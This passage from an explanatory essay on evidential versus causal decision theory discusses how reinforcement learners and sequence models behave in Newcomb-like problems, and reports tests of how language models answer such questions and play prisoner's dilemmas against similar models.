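of the time. They lose three percentage points compared with players who report perfectly, and still do much better than the 15% they would get by following their inclinations. In the smoking lesion, by contrast, introspection that was right nine times in ten was not good enough to reconcile evidential and causal theory.

If players win more when someone uses their recorded intentions, the intentions must carry information about the hidden cause. The players don't have to understand this, because a computer or an experimenter can do the conditioning for them. To test whether people use their own inclinations as evidence, an experiment would have to show them how earlier players with each intention did on each machine, and then let them choose.

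Asking could also change the inclination. A player asked to name a machine may stop to think, and then name a different one from the one she would have played. Quattrone and Tversky avoided this by asking only after the second trial, when the question could no longer affect how long anyone held out, though embarrassment could still affect the answers. An experimenter who needs to know the intention beforehand can have a second group play without being asked. If asking makes no difference, players who state an intention and follow it should choose each machine as often as the second group and win as often, which in the greedy casino is 15% of the time. A win rate closer to 30% would mean that the question had weakened the link between the hidden cause and the inclination, and that records of players who weren't asked were no longer a reliable guide.

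## Learning agents whose choices carry evidence

Programs that learn to act can face the same problems as the gambler and the homeowner. Other agents may respond to what a program is disposed to do, as Newcomb's predictor does. A program may also have learned from people who knew things it cannot observe, so its choices look like evidence of facts that never influenced those choices.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

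In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with a self-driving car that randomly drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving probably comes out better. But if the car always drives carefully and people know this, they cut in front of it, which makes its journeys longer and reduces the safety benefit of careful driving. The reward for an act therefore depends partly on the car's *policy*, the probabilities with which it takes each act.

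Their version of Newcomb's problem works the same way. The transparent box is worth 5, and the opaque box is worth 10 if it is full. The chance that it is full equals the learner's probability of taking one box:

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for two boxes | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
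| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. A *value-based* learner doesn't find it, because it never compares the figures in the last column. It keeps an estimate of the reward for each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. If it starts out taking one box 90% of the time, its estimates approach 9 for one box and 14 for two, so it takes two boxes more often. Both rewards then fall, but taking two boxes still earns 5 more. The learner ends up always taking two boxes, and its average reward drops from 9.5 to 5.

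Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every act it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that very policy. They prove that a value-based learner can settle only on such policies. If the learner's policy approaches a limit, the rewards settle down too, provided that small changes in the policy change them only slightly. Since the learner keeps trying every act, its estimates approach the true rewards under the limiting policy. If that policy included an act that was worse than another, the learner would eventually estimate a lower reward for it and almost stop taking it. Its policy would then move away from the supposed limit.

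This is close to Jeffrey's ratifiability, with the policy in place of the decision. Jeffrey needed accidents to separate the act from the decision, but a learner's act can depart from its policy whenever it explores. Exploratory acts also give no evidence about what is in the opaque box, because the predictor responds only to the policy's probabilities.

The same learner behaves differently when the predictor foresees each individual act. If the forecasts are right 90% of the time, taking one box yields 9 on average and taking both yields 0.1 · 15 + 0.9 · 5 = 6, so the learner comes to take one box. Although neither decision theory is built into it, the learner follows the causal recommendation when the forecast tracks its policy and the evidential one when the forecast tracks its acts.

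The learner can also keep taking one box if it stops exploring early. Without endless exploration, the theorem requires only that the acts the learner keeps taking be equally good, which is always true if there is only one. Such a learner earns 10 because it never finds out that taking two boxes would pay 15.

### Learners that never settle

Some environments have a ratifiable policy that the learner cannot reach. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and the journey costs nothing. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the learner does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns an average of 5.

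A common type of learner, called *ε-greedy*, takes the act with the highest estimate except in a small share of exploratory trials. Suppose that share is 10% and the learner currently prefers Damascus. Staying then earns 1 on average and fleeing earns 9, so the estimate for fleeing eventually overtakes the estimate for staying. The learner switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens in reverse. Its policy never settles, because it always has a favorite and so can never choose the two cities with equal probability. The share of time it spends in each city may still settle.

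A *softmax* learner changes its probabilities smoothly as its estimates change, and gradually becomes more decisive. In simulations of a version where death in Aleppo is worth 5, learners that became decisive slowly enough reliably settled on fleeing two thirds of the time, which is both ratifiable and optimal. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which even a softmax learner almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose each act a third of the time, and near that policy the rewards push the learner away from it.

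One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of acts. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier studies, learners that did this came to choose the policy with the highest evidential value among those they considered. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It also uses small Newcomb-like problems to test an agent that plans by its lowest expected reward across a set of possible models.

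### Mistaking one's own output for an expert's

A *sequence model* predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do with text. A designer can train one on records of an expert at work and then let it act by carrying out its own predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how this can fail. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the records don't include that knowledge. They show only which box the expert opened and that it contained the prize:

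P(opens box 1) = P(opens box 2) = ½

P(prize | opens box 1) = P(prize | opens box 2) = 1

If the model now has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then treats its pick as if an expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty. Half the time it finds the frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. Their remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, which leaves the probability of each location at one half:

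P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

With one choice, the error spoils only the forecast, but over many choices it can also cost the model reward. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine problem with five arms. The best arm, θ, pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. After an act a and an outcome o, the two ways of updating are

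Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Suppose the model first plays arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by three. But under conditioning, the choice also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they double. The model's probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, even though its only play of that arm lost. Under intervening, the probability falls to about 8%. The paper prints three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The conditioning model became stuck on a wrong arm in two of its runs, while the intervening model moved to the best arm in all three. These six runs are only an illustration, but the doubled odds explain why the conditioning model repeats its mistakes.

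The model's mistake is to use the expert's statistics for its own acts, even though only the expert's choice depends on where the prize is. An evidential reasoner with accurate beliefs about its own choices would also give the prize a probability of one half, so this is not an argument against evidential reasoning. Pearl's students make a similar mistake when they compare themselves with the wrong group.

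The same mistake can occur in systems that choose acts based on which ones accompanied high scores in the records. Ortega and colleagues point out that requesting a high score is a choice by the user. If the model treats the requested score as an observation, it infers that the hidden circumstances are favorable, even though the request did nothing to make them so.

In a conversation, a language model's own words are actions and the user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction, and later repeats the claim, because its first statement still counts as evidence about the menu. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the facts clear.

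One way to train a model to treat its outputs as interventions is to let it choose its own acts and have an expert say at each step what the right act would have been. The training penalizes the model for giving the expert's chosen act a low probability. Records of an expert's past behavior are not enough on their own, because once the model departs from what the expert did, the records don't contain what would have happened next or what the expert would have advised.

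### When past acts really are evidence

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* treats past acts in the opposite way. All the decision rules it compares for agents that act many times, including the causal one, count the agent's past acts as evidence about the hidden state. In one case, a variant of the smoking lesion, a parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. An agent that has just petted a kitten should be more confident that it has the parasite. This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' advice, because here the hidden state influences the agent itself, whereas the location of the prize influenced only the expert.

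A language model could be in the kitten lover's position. Suppose a user correctly says at the start of a long conversation which box contains the prize. The model writes down a box, and names the user's box 90% of the time. The user's message then drops out of the text that the model can still process. What the model wrote is now its only evidence, and opening the box it named will win 90% of the time. If it treats those words as an intervention, it must go back to guessing and will win 50% of the time. It should condition on what it wrote earlier and intervene only on the act it is choosing now:

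P(prize | wrote "box 1", do(opens box 1)) = 0.9

This is the intent-conditioned rule, with the earlier words in place of the inclination. A learner in the rigged casino gets less reward if it discards the inclination, for the same reason.

### Knowing the causes of one's own acts

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) show that conditioning on an act and intervening on it give the same probabilities when the learner observes every direct cause of the act. In their example, a hockey player shoots only when he is healthy and close to the goal. A shot from there scores if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper isn't, and each of them is healthy half the time. A coach who can't see the player's health observes that half of the close-range shots score. If the coach ordered the player to always shoot from there, only a quarter would score, because the player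 would be unhealthy half the time. The player knows his own health, and when he is healthy, the observed and causal probabilities are both one half.

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience is always in the player's position, because it is "transparent to itself". The tickle defense requires the same self-knowledge, and Lewis's objection applies here too. The assumption of transparency is more plausible for a program whose designer can record every input to its choices than for a person, and the gamblers in the rigged casino do not satisfy it.

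Even when the assumption holds, a learner can miss useful information. In the casino, a program that ignores its first inclination can estimate each machine's average payout correctly and never learn that recording the inclination would let it win more often. The assumption doesn't help the learner in Newcomb's problem either. Its estimate that two boxes pay 5 more is causally correct under every policy, but the learner still ends up with half of what it could have had.

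### Rules for many steps

*Sequential Extensions* finds one natural version of causal decision theory and two of evidential decision theory for an agent that will act again later. The causal agent updates on everything it has done and seen, then treats its next act as an intervention. An *action-evidential* agent also counts its next act as evidence about the hidden state. A *policy-evidential* agent counts its whole plan for the future as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. The two evidential rules are the same when only one act is left.

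The two evidential agents act differently if they can pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite before they might meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten, takes this plan as a sign that it doesn't have the parasite, and so skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent wouldn't pet a kitten either, but it draws no conclusion from this until it meets one, so it sees the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor and would pet the kitten. There is only one causal rule because a planned intervention, like a present one, gives no evidence about its causes.

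The policy-evidential agent forgoes a useful treatment because of an act it has only imagined, so its reasoning is a purer case of managing the news than Susan's. Both kinds of evidential agent also refuse a free look into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing what was inside.

Before the prediction, the causal agent will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The fine makes taking one box the better choice, the predictor foresees this, and the agent ends up with $700,000. The evidential agents get the full $1,000,000 without a contract.

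The causal rule also requires knowledge that records of acts and outcomes can't supply. *Sequential Extensions* shows that every model has a counterpart with a single hidden state that gives the same probabilities for everything the agent observes. The evidential rules recommend the same acts in both models, but in the counterpart the causal rule agrees with the action-evidential one. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about the prize and the frog. If opening a box caused the prize to be there, the records would look the same, and the model would correctly predict the prize in whichever box it opened.

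### Language models on Newcomb-like questions

The main test of how language models reason about such problems is DTBench, a 2024 dataset by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. According to the research organization Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones favored evidential answers more often. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

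The attitude scores are hard to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an online post about that model, includes a question about whether an assistant must warn a user when it notices that her program will learn to behave as causal theory recommends. "No" counts as the causal answer, but someone could give it for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

Emery Cooper sorted 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory. On 13 of them, functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory, so a preference for the functional theory cannot explain most of the disagreement. One of the 13 resembles the smoking lesion problem. In that question, an evidential reasoner who accepts the tickle defense would choose the equivalent of smoking, but the model chose the equivalent of abstaining.

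Other models have usually chosen to smoke. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal test that put several problems to seven leading models of early 2026. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. Six answered the smoking lesion question, and all six would smoke, though one had little confidence in its answer. The test used few prompts and included the smoking question in the same conversations as the other problems.

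The post suggests that these answers fit functional decision theory best. They fit Ahmed's position equally well, since he takes one box and uses the tickle defense to justify smoking. The termite letter would be a better test, because evidential and functional decision theory differ on whether to pay.

The author also asked whether the models would change their answer if the opaque box held at most $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an evidential value of about $991, and taking both has a value of about $1,010. Taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Two models switched to taking both boxes. Another calculated nearly the same values and still took one box, which is hard to justify under evidential or functional theory, since both would use those figures.

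### Playing against a similar model

Kundu and colleagues tested choices in games as well as opinions. They told each of nine models that it was playing a prisoner's dilemma against another agent, and gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the two were. They sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten samples, but never at 100%.

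The models' written reasoning partly explains the difference. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent that it could not influence, as a causal theorist would. Other models used the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated an expected payoff from it. But some cooperation seems to have had little to do with evidence. Three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that reflected only random noise.

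Kundu and colleagues model the evidential calculation with a number b, the chance that the other player will depart from their common strategy in the same way. For example, mutual cooperation might pay each player 3, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 5 and cooperating alone 0. If both are defecting, a player who considers cooperating expects 3b, which is more than the current payoff of 1 when b is above one third. If both are cooperating, a player who considers defecting expects b + 5 · (1 − b) = 5 − 4b, which is less than the current payoff of 3 when b is above one half. At b = 0, only mutual defection is stable. Defection is also the only ratifiable policy, in Bell and colleagues' sense, against an opponent who uses the same policy.

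Training could make this kind of cooperation disappear. Suppose a developer samples many answers from one model, pairs them with each other, and reinforces those that score above the average. If a share q of the answers cooperate, cooperating earns about 3q and defecting about 1 + 4q. Defecting earns more whatever q is, so training reinforces it until no answer cooperates. The average payoff, which could have been as high as 3, falls to 1. The learner in Newcomb's problem loses its reward in the same way.

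### Can a model report its leaning?

A model can use its inclination as evidence only if it has access to that inclination. When *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* lowered the prize to $1,001, Claude Opus 4.5 still took one box, but added that, on introspection, part of the appeal of one box had come from the size of the original million-dollar prize. The author wonders whether this was self-awareness or a trained imitation of it. The model's answer alone is not enough to decide, and its choice doesn't support the report either, because it took one box at both prizes.

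In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two profiles that differ in several graded attributes, and ask the models which attribute mattered most. With enough such choices, an experimenter can check whether changing the attribute a model names really changes its choice.

A report of *which* option a model leans toward is easier to check. An experimenter can compare it with the choices of many fresh copies given the same prompt without the question about leaning. If 80% of the copies take one box, a copy that reports leaning toward one box is at least describing the usual choice. But when the copies differ only by random sampling, a particular copy's leaning adds no information about the world beyond what the prompt already contains. The leaning becomes useful evidence only if it was partly caused by something hidden from the copy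 when it makes its final choice, such as a message it can no longer read.
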